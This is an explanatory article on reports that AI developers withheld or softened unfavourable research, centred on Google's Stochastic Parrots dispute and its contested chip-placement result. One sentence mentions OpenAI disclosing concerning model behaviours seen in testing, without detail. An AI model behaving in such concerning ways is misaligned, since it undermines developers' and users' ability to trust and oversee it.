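# Reports that AI developers withheld or reshaped their own research

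## What it means for research to be withheld or reshaped

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, that builds large AI models. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from the developers, which run the tests, keep the usage records and employ many of the leading researchers. Since 2020, current and former employees, among others, have alleged that some developers blocked, delayed or edited research that reflected badly on them. If they are right, some of the most useful findings are missing from the public record, and outsiders have few other sources.

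Industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Research has also moved toward industry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI papers of five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities published more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers received 119,845 citations and the universities' received 78,858. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

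An outsider who doubts a company's result usually can't redo the work, because only the developer has the logs of what users asked, the reports of safety incidents and the full results of internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, says that building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the drop may come from new criteria and new companies. The index also found that developers tend to publish test results with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them.

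The public depends almost entirely on insiders for information about models that a company has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described such models in November 2026, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports the companies' replies. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company may slow or hold back releases even when that is costly, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

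Suppose ten teams inside a company test a product. Seven find no harm and three find some, but only the seven publish. Every published paper is honest, but a careful reader who reads them all will conclude that the product is harmless.

An unfavourable finding is a result that could hurt the developer's reputation, sales, legal position or standing with regulators. A developer withholds research when it stops the work, blocks or delays publication, or keeps the results internal. It reshapes research when it has the questions, data, wording or conclusions changed before others see them. A developer does both when it has the most unfavourable table cut from a paper before publication.

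### Where a finding can disappear

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer suspects that the company's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. She wants to sample real conversations, have doctors grade the answers, and publish the comparison.

The researcher needs her manager's approval, and he may refuse. He may also suggest a respectable question that is unlikely to have an embarrassing answer, such as whether the chatbot helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on corporate influence over science and found companies funding this kind of "safe" research in all eight industries it covered, from tobacco to gambling. Technology was not among them, so the finding applies to AI developers only by analogy. A refusal at this stage is very hard to detect later because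 there is no result to leak.

Suppose the manager agrees. To make the comparison, she has to know which users are not native speakers, but a company lawyer advises against recording this because it is sensitive and a court might one day ask for the file. Or suppose she collects the conversations, and a colleague deletes them under a data-retention rule before the doctors have finished grading. Legg and colleagues recount a real example of similar legal advice. British American Tobacco's lawyers advised the company not to do research in countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil, where the results might help people who were suing it.

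Even if the data survive, the study can stop halfway. After 400 graded answers, the doctors have found serious errors in 18% of replies to people with broken English and 9% of replies to everyone else. Then a reorganisation moves the researcher's two engineers to a product team, and the study stops without anyone forbidding it. By contrast, when Philip Morris's research on nicotine addiction in rats gave unwelcome results, the company told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never publish.

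Say she finishes anyway and submits her draft to publication review, the internal approval she needs before releasing it. The reviewers will request some changes that improve the paper, but they will also ask her to change "worse advice" to "variation in advice", or to cut the examples a journalist would quote.

The statistical results can also change while the data stay the same. Suppose she tested ten medical topics separately, and the gap for heart disease has a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 2 percent of the time if no real difference existed. That is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it counts as a finding. A standard correction for making ten comparisons lowers the cut-off to 0.005, so it no longer counts. The correction is good practice, and it skews the record only if the company insists on it for unfavorable results but not for favorable ones.

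Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that work from Meta shows a double standard in statistical testing. An internal study of benefits to well-being used a threshold of p < 0.1. Joint studies with academics on the 2020 American election used stricter corrections, which raised the p-value for a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform from 0.015 to a non-significant 0.076. This argument compares separate studies by different teams, so it is evidence that standards were uneven, but not that anyone was instructed to make them so.

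The reviewers of the invented paper may refuse it outright, or ask the researcher to wait until the next model is on sale. By then her results describe a product that few people use, and the company can truthfully call them out of date. This is why delay counts as withholding. The tactic is familiar enough in other fields that researchers ask about it in surveys. *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, a study of people who had run trials of health programmes, asked whether a funder had delayed their findings until a better moment, for instance after an election. It asked separately about pressure to leave findings out, to alter conclusions and to change methods.

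Finally, she may resign and want to tell someone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that extensive non-disclosure agreements generally bind scientists in the technology industry. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company, can restrict her further. The law protects some reports of wrongdoing, called protected disclosures, from retaliation and contractual secrecy, but a disappointing test result is not obviously wrongdoing.

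Outside evaluators, independent organisations that test a developer's models or practices with its consent, can face similar obstacles. Their reports may be redacted, meaning that passages are removed before publication.

### Ordinary reasons for not publishing

At every one of these points the developer could give a decent reason, and the reason might be true.

The most obvious reason research goes unpublished is that people run out of time. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) reports that about half of all medical and health studies are never published. In the surveys it reviewed, a median of 85 percent of the unpublished studies had never been submitted to a journal. *A multi-state model analysis of the time from ethical approval to publication* reports that investigators' main explanation is lack of time or low priority, followed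 by results that seemed unimportant and then by rejection. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes a similar pattern in AI, where negative results take effort to write up and attract few citations. So the fact that a company never published a study is, by itself, weak evidence of anything. But the people at a company who decide which studies are low priority may have a stake in that decision.

A "negative" result in the medical literature mostly means that the researchers found no effect. An unfavourable finding about an AI product is often the opposite, because the researchers looked for harm and found it, which is a result journals like to publish. Ordinary publication bias is therefore a better explanation for a missing study of a safeguard that had little effect than for a missing study of harm.

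Weak methods are a good reason to hold a paper back. In the hypothetical study, the doctors might have disagreed with one another about half the answers. A reviewer would be right to object to that, and the objection becomes suspicious only if a study with the same flaw but favorable results was approved the month before.

Outsiders find it harder to judge whether trade secrets justify withholding research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose their training data, including intellectual property, competition and the security of their models, but says that nondisclosure can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also acknowledges that companies may fear leaks to competitors even when they share test results only with a regulator. But a developer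 can usually report how often a chatbot errs without explaining how it built the chatbot, so protecting trade secrets is a better reason to remove details from a paper than to withhold the whole paper.

Developers have good reason to delay publishing some dangerous results. Working instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, for example, would help attackers, so a sensible developer fixes the vulnerability before publishing. Once it is fixed, that reason no longer applies, and a developer that still hasn't published a year later needs another justification for withholding the paper.

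Medical conversations are among the most private kinds of data, so deleting them may be right, but it also destroys any evidence they contain. Four members of Meta's staff have alleged that the company deleted and edited evidence of harm to children. Meta has answered that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. In principle, deleting a file could both protect a minor's privacy and remove evidence of harm.

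Legal advice may be the clearest example of a reason for withholding or reshaping research that is both sincere and convenient. A lawyer's job is to limit the company's legal exposure, and a document that records a known harm adds to it. A lawyer giving honest advice can therefore recommend the same thing as someone deliberately trying to keep the harm quiet.

### Three questions, and what would answer them

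An allegation that a developer suppressed research bundles together several claims, which need separate answers:

1. Did an unfavourable finding exist?
2. Did the developer hold it back or change it?
3. Was its being unfavourable the reason?

Reports often show one of these and assume the others. If the manager in the invented example refuses the study, there is a suspicion but no finding. If publication review blocks the finished paper, it is clear that the finding exists and the company held it back, but a reviewer may have sincerely believed the objection about the doctors.

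Motive is the hardest to establish, partly because people usually have several. The best test would compare how the same reviewers treated favorable and unfavorable findings from studies of similar quality. That requires a list of every study the company started. Medicine has something close to this in its trial registries and ethics committee files, which let researchers estimate that half the studies were never published. Technology journals do not typically require registration. So selective publication, the release of results at different rates depending on what they show, could be widespread at a developer without outsiders being able to measure it.

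The remaining evidence concerns particular cases and varies greatly in strength. Anonymous sources in the press are the weakest kind. A reporter may know who they are and may have found many of them, but readers can't tell what the sources saw firsthand or whether they hold a grudge. A named person's statement is better because the speaker risks their reputation and others can challenge the details. But it still gives only one side of a dispute, often from someone who left on bad terms.

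Internal documents and sworn testimony are stronger evidence still, because a document may predate the dispute and a witness can be prosecuted for lying under oath. For example, *The Devil they Knew* coded the internal papers of companies that made PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals, for six strategies of influence, including the suppression of unfavourable research. Leaked documents can be selective, however, because whoever leaks them chooses which ones to release.

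The study itself is the best evidence, because readers can check whether the finding was sound. But it will contain little about why the company withheld it, and a single email from a reviewer may be more useful for establishing that.

The same standard applies to a company's denial. A spokesperson's statement, much like a former employee's, is an unsworn claim by an interested party, and it is more credible if the company releases the paper or the review comments.

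AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has published 22 cases, 16 of them anonymous. It names the suppression of knowledge about AI risks as one of two concerns that recur in the cases with named whistleblowers. AIWI worked from public sources and did not contact the companies, so an entry in its collection and the news story behind it count as one piece of evidence. Finding no cases does little to show that none occurred. Legg and colleagues warn that a blank cell in their table of industries means only that they did not identify any such activity.

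### Industry capture

Industry capture is the claim that research done or funded by companies comes to serve their interests. This claim is broader than suppression and could be true even if nobody hid a result, because a company can fund researchers whose sincere views suit it without interfering in their work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies already influence the evidence that governments would use to regulate them.

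Evidence from other fields gives the worry some support. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* recounts that in research on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes, most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect, while nearly all independent ones found a link. But *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* credits corporate money with advancing many branches of science. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, though the study also stresses the value of the companies' data and talent.

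Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the AI companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. The figure for the universities was only 6 percent, so commercial interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Academics' lack of access to the data may be another part of it.

People most often cite the bad news that developers publish about themselves as evidence against capture. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported such disclosures of worrying model behaviour in September 2026, and a research programme that served only its owner would hardly have produced them.

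## Google's dispute over a paper on large language models, 2020–2021

In November 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its research team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. About two weeks later she no longer worked there. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Before the paper came out in March 2021, Reuters reported that Google's reviewers had asked for changes to at least three other papers.

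### What the paper argued

A language model is software trained on a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. By early 2021 another model had 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether such models had become too big. They based their argument on published studies rather than new experiments.

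Bender and colleagues first discussed the environmental effects of training large models. One team had estimated that training a single model, while also searching automatically for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure used an unusually large amount of energy, though. Training the basic version of BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues also pointed out that people in the Maldives and Sudan face some of the worst effects of climate change, but nobody was building models of this size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

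Bender and colleagues also criticized the training data, which came mostly from the internet and which nobody had examined closely. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. The makers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

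The last main worry in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that people mistake fluent text for understanding. The researchers argued that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no reference to meaning, and that the reader supplies the meaning. They therefore called it a "stochastic parrot", "stochastic" meaning governed by probability. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The claim that these models understand nothing is probably the most contestable in the paper, but it wasn't among the objections Google made public.

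### From approval to departure

Two emails from the dispute are public in full. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed one from Gebru to an internal mailing list and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, to his staff. Dean also put his own email online (MIT Technology Review, 2020), so its wording isn't in doubt. Much of the rest of the account comes from *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a long WIRED reconstruction that relies partly on Gebru's memory and notes.

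Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started the paper in September 2020. Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told Google's communications department. According to Vice, she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later. The authors then sent it to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

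In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting. Gebru wrote to the mailing list that the invitation had arrived about two and a half hours beforehand, with no stated topic. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to retract it or remove the Google employees' names.

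On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document containing Google's criticisms, which he was not allowed to send her. According to her notes, the document contained no specific edits. Its unnamed authors thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they claimed Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems it described. Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper.

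On 1 December, Gebru wrote two emails. In one, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once her team could cope without her. In the other, sent to the mailing list, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the documents made no difference.

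Kacholia turned the deal down the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Dean told staff that Google accepted Gebru's decision to resign. By his account, she had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, along with their exact feedback, and had said that she would otherwise "work on an end date". Data Center Dynamics reported that the email with her conditions had not been published, but the two sides describe it similarly. Gebru offered to leave if her conditions were not met, on a date still to be settled. Google refused her conditions, chose the date itself and cited her conduct, which looks more like dismissing her than accepting a resignation.

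Whether Gebru resigned or was fired matters less for the paper than for her. Google had ordered her to withdraw the paper before she wrote either email, and Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agree the company asked for the withdrawal. Her message to the mailing list may help explain why Google wanted her gone so quickly, but it can't explain the earlier order.

### Dean's reasons and the replies to them

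Dean's first reason was that the paper was submitted for review too late. He wrote that Google requires two weeks for review, but the authors shared this paper a day before the conference's deadline, and someone approved it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback.

Gebru's colleagues replied in a public letter that reviews rarely followed the two-week rule. According to Vice, they said that most internal reviews took place right before a deadline and 41 percent after it. If that is right, lateness was normal and doesn't explain why Google treated this paper differently. Gebru added that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment and that public relations and policy staff had known about it for two months without objecting. Still, sharing a draft widely doesn't guarantee a proper review, and Dean could reasonably say that the approval came too soon.

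He also objected to the paper's quality, writing that it "ignored too much relevant research". In his account, it described the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later work that made them much more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it. These are ordinary scholarly criticisms, and they could be correct. But authors can usually add missing citations in an afternoon or two, and Simonite points out that such complaints normally end in a revision, which Gebru had asked for the chance to make. Other Google researchers told Simonite that managers often worried about publications on AI, but that authors could generally work through the objections.

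The published version can't show who was right about the citations, because the authors revised it after the dispute. Its footnotes cite web pages they opened in January 2021, and it covers a model released that year. It mentions tools for measuring energy use and compressed models that match BERT at a much smaller size, but some or all of that may be missing from the draft that Google's reviewers read.

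The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. These independent readers thought it good enough to publish, but Dean's criticisms could still be right, because reviewers often accept papers with gaps.

Many of Gebru's colleagues wanted to know who had made the decision. By the Friday after her exit, nearly 800 Google employees and more than 1,100 outside supporters had signed an open letter demanding that Google explain it, VentureBeat reported. Google told Simonite it had been secretive because managers feared Gebru would spread the reviewers' feedback around the company.

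### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described an additional review of research at Google. Their story, also published by Business Recorder as *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers. Google already screened papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. According to three employees, it added a "sensitive topics" review in June 2020 that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting certain projects.

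The list of topics included the analysis of faces and emotions, and any system that sorted people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also included China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, self-driving vehicles, software that recommends content, and bias in Google's own services. According to an internal page, seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Extra review is reasonable for some of these topics, since a system that guesses people's politics from their faces could do real harm. But requiring public relations staff to be involved before a study of bias in Google's own services begins can also prevent researchers from ever reaching an unfavourable finding.

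Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light.

The best-documented case concerned a paper on recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". One author later told the reviewers that the team had removed every reference to Google's products. The draft that Reuters saw mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also doesn't credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't establish. The tone clearly became more positive, but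 Reuters quoted only short phrases from each version, so the overall balance may have changed less than those phrases suggest.

A single source said that Google reviewers had asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages. The published text says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations. A reader could connect the two statements, but the evidence that anyone at Google asked for this wording is much weaker.

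The last paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. A person familiar with the draft said that it explained how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and that the authors removed this explanation after the review. Google then published the paper with the technical result intact.

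Simonite describes a similar-sounding complaint from Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher. Carlini wrote internally that company lawyers had altered a paper on large language models, which came out after Gebru's departure. He said their changes played down the problems and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Simonite doesn't name the paper, but it may well be the one about leaked training data, in which case both reports describe the same episode.

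Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. In a separate statement that month, Dean said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its paper reviews because too many checks "can become cumbersome". He also said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That number is fair evidence against the claim that Google blocked all such work, but not against complaints about the wording of particular papers, which would be among the 200.

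Some of the friction began before the new policy. Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning, from 2016, was delayed for months while managers debated whether the company should work on the subject at all, according to Simonite. Margaret Mitchell, who later led the ethics team with Gebru, then had rounds of meetings with lawyers over a study of software that detects smiles.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the new rules

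Mitchell, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, told Reuters that blocking research for reasons other than its quality would be censorship. Fortune (2021) reported that she had also publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Sources inside the company told Simonite that Mitchell believed discrimination had contributed to Gebru's exit and wrote a script to search her own work email for notes on incidents of alleged discrimination.

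Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021, saying she had set off a security system, and fired her on 19 February. It cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Her lawyers said she had been raising concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since a person can break a security rule while collecting evidence of discrimination. Neither involves a suppressed research result, so the dismissal adds little to the evidence that Google withheld research. The dismissal did, however, remove the remaining leader of the team that had produced the disputed paper. Bengio, who had managed both women, left for Apple.

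After Google internally reviewed Gebru's departure, Dean told staff he was sorry that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". He put Marian Croak, an executive who had earlier shown interest in Gebru's paper, in charge of a merged group for responsible AI. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had asked to know who reviewed a paper and why, but nothing in Simonite's account suggests that authors would learn more about their reviewers under the new arrangement. Google's handling of research came into question again in 2022, in the dispute over its chip-design result, and in 2025, over Google DeepMind's publication rules.

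### What Google withheld and what it reshaped

The paper contained what could loosely be called an unfavourable finding. It discussed BERT, which by then helped to run Google's search engine, and questioned whether models of that kind should keep growing. But it was a survey, so if Google had stopped its publication, the public would have lost an argument from prominent Google researchers rather than new data.

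Google tried to withhold the paper but had limited power to do so, because Bender and her student, Angelina McMillan-Major, worked for a university and didn't need Google's permission. A paper with only Google authors might never have been published. Bender and McMillan-Major presented the paper as planned on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

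The company got some of what it wanted, because the published paper lists no author with a Google affiliation. Gebru's affiliation is Black in AI, a group she co-founded, and Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three more collaborators whose names are missing from the published paper. Simonite likewise reports that three other people from Gebru's team worked on it.

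Google's motive is harder to establish. One option it gave Gebru was to remove the Google names, which would have left any flaws in the paper uncorrected. Google was therefore at least partly protecting its name, but it could have been worried about weak scholarship or about criticism. The complaint that the paper was too bleak and the reported role of product leaders suggest that criticism was the concern, as does an anonymous employee's remark to Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others at Google suspected a turf war between rival ethics teams. Dean's early encouragement is also evidence against Google having set out to block any paper on the subject. The reviewers' document is not public, nor are their comments on any comparable favourable paper.

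The evidence of motive is stronger for the recommendation paper, because there the manager's instruction was about tone. That case should also worry readers more. The dispute over Stochastic Parrots made the paper famous, and anyone can now read the argument that Google didn't want to publish. But readers of the recommendation paper couldn't have known from it that an earlier draft had warned about polarization and named YouTube.

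## Google's unpublished challenge to its own chip-design result, 2022

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* that their software could lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human experts. Another group at Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee, tested the software and concluded that older methods beat it. Google refused to publish the group's paper and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He alleges that Google fired him for reporting fraud. Google says that the paper fell below its standards, and one of the *Nature* paper's lead authors accuses him of harassment. Chatterjee's paper, unlike Gebru's survey, reported measurements that outsiders could check.

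### How the software places blocks

A chip has hundreds of thousands or millions of tiny standard cells and perhaps a few hundred much larger blocks, called macros, many of which are memory. Someone has to decide where the macros go. If two blocks that exchange a lot of data are far apart, the wires between them are long and signals arrive late. If too many wires cross the same area, they don't fit. There are far too many possible arrangements to try every one.

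*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes software that uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from a score. The software divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler program then fits in clusters of standard cells and computes the score, called the "proxy cost", from the estimated wire length and how crowded the cells and wires are. A lower proxy cost is better. It is a quick stand-in for the chip's real quality, which engineers learn only after other software has routed every wire. Engineers can also pre-train the placement software, which means training it on other chips before using it on a new one.

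The researchers' main claim was that in under six hours the software produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. They also reported beating two automatic methods. Simulated annealing, from 1983, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, plus some that worsen it, to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, an academic program, treats the blocks as electric charges that push one another apart.

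### The tests inside Google

Chatterjee's group had to judge whether the software, which Google later named AlphaChip, had commercial potential. The fullest account of the group's work is Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), from his lawsuit against Google. He swore to the complaint under penalty of perjury, and it quotes many internal emails, but he and his lawyers chose which ones to quote.

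In 2020 Google compared its own software with human engineers and two commercial programs on 20 blocks. Google's software came first on 13. Chatterjee told Dean, who was also the senior author of the *Nature* paper, that eight different versions of the software had produced those 13 wins. He also wrote that the commercial programs had run on default settings, and that a third of one program's runs had failed and no one had found out why.

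Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) describe what is probably the same contest in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They say their method beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest, and that the engineers who ranked the layouts didn't know which method had made each one. Blind ranking prevents favouritism among the judges, but it can't correct for a commercial program that was badly installed.

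Chatterjee's group also compared the software with simulated annealing. In October 2020 he emailed Dean and others that annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. After an argument among managers, the group ran another study to settle the matter. By Chatterjee's account, it found in March 2021 that the two methods did about equally well on most blocks, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. He says that a member of the original team reproduced these results. He alleges that none of this appeared in the *Nature* paper, published three months later.

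Google was meanwhile negotiating a cloud-computing deal, potentially worth $120 million, with a company that made one of the commercial programs. According to the complaint, Goldie wrote in September 2020 that Google could say it did not want to turn its software into a product, and that the company would then assume the software didn't compare all that favourably. Chatterjee wanted to tell the company outright that it didn't, and he cites the exchange as evidence of attempted fraud. The exchange shows that Goldie preferred to be vague, but she expected the company to draw the unfavourable conclusion, which weakens the charge of fraud. In the same email, she also called it reasonable to say that the software had compared favourably overall.

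In June 2021 Chatterjee and his co-authors began writing "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". The paper reported that RePlAce achieved 26 percent better wire length with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing on public test chips that academics had used for nearly two decades. They suggested that Google's coarse grid pushed small blocks further apart than necessary. They also reported that six hours of annealing beat reinforcement learning with 48 hours of pre-training and another six hours on the chips themselves.

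### The refusal and the dismissal

The group asked for permission to publish in November 2021, and Google set up a special committee to decide. In a sworn declaration quoted by Goldie and colleagues, the committee's chair, Jon Orwant, said the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee doubted the draft's figures for reinforcement learning because another Google team had reproduced the original results. Goldie and colleagues say they also gave the committee short scripts that produced much better figures, enough to beat the annealing, but they don't print the numbers.

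This objection is serious because a comparison is unfair if one side runs badly. Chatterjee himself had made the same objection about the commercial programs in 2020.

Google told Reuters that software licences had prevented it from including some tests in the *Nature* paper, according to the story as published by Inquirer, *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). Goldie and colleagues say that standard licences forbid public comparisons with commercial programs. That explains why Google said nothing about the two commercial tools, but "Stronger Baselines" relied on annealing and RePlAce, which are not commercial products.

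Chatterjee says the committee told him of its refusal on 23 March 2022, although Goldie and colleagues date the decision to February. He replied that he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and to the board of its parent company. Google fired him in March, according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires Senior Researcher In Latest AI Row*, and said only that he had been "terminated with cause". Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)* gives the same order of events. Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied it.

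The dispute over Chatterjee's conduct predated the paper. In April 2021 Google gave him a written warning for making "uncredible" claims of fraud and academic misconduct. Google's investigator later declared that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud, which Chatterjee denies. Eli Collins, the executive who delivered the warning, had written months earlier that he saw no bullying, only a sceptical researcher "rationally worried" about overselling the software to a partner. The warning supports Google's position that it had concerns beyond the paper. But Google's complaint was mostly that Chatterjee had told colleagues the research was fraudulent, so his behaviour is hard to separate from his criticism.

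The complaint also describes pressure on a co-author, Amir Yazdanbakhsh. In 2021 he wrote that he had taken his name off an earlier report at his manager's request and that he feared retaliation because the manager was an author of the *Nature* paper. Chatterjee alleges that the manager later denied Yazdanbakhsh a promotion, citing the time he had spent on "Stronger Baselines".

Chatterjee sued in May 2022 under a California law that protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The protection applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so he didn't have to prove that anyone committed fraud. He expressly does not claim in his complaint that the refusal to publish was retaliation, so even a verdict in his favour wouldn't settle whether Google should have released the paper. How the case ended is unclear. Goldie and colleagues quoted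 from the court file in November 2024 without mentioning a verdict or settlement.

### What outsiders found

Someone leaked "Stronger Baselines" within days of the refusal. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, say it appeared on 28 March 2022. Google had put much of its code online that January, so after the leak the San Diego researchers had most of what they needed to test the competing claims. They built their annealing program from the description in the leaked paper.

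*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) broadly supported Chatterjee's position on annealing. For the paper, Cheng and Kahng's team rewrote two parts of Google's code that were available only in a form they couldn't read. Cheng and Kahng were not entirely neutral, because they had helped to create RePlAce.

Goldie and colleagues replied that this study hadn't tested their method. It skipped pre-training, and they compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. In their own test on a public chip called Ariane, the software took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it reached in six hours with it. They also said the San Diego team had gathered experience with 26 processes instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training too early on at least four test chips. The team had used 45- and 12-nanometre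 manufacturing technologies, which are much older than the ones Google designs for. Goldie and colleagues said even this weakened version had outperformed RePlAce.

The San Diego team answered the objection about pre-training by saying that Google's code had come without scripts for it, and that Google's documentation from January 2022 had described results without it as "comparable or better" than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues say the code always supported pre-training. The objections about limited computing and early stopping were stronger, since both could have made the software's results somewhat worse, but only a new experiment could show how much.

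*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a peer-reviewed paper that describes the situation as of November 2025, tested a pre-trained version that Google had released in August 2024. The researchers raised the number of processes to 256, doubled the recommended amount of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They still used eight graphics processors, as Google's documentation did for Ariane. As a check, they ran Google's version of Ariane and got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published, which is good evidence that they were running the software competently.

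They then tried three chip designs in three manufacturing technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip did better on timing in six. RePlAce produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in six cases but had a worse proxy cost in all nine. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the finished chip's main measures in five of six cases.

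The results for one design, BlackParrot in 45-nanometre technology, show why the choice of measure matters. "Lateness" here means the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Lateness (nanoseconds) | Proxy cost | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
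| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | none counted |

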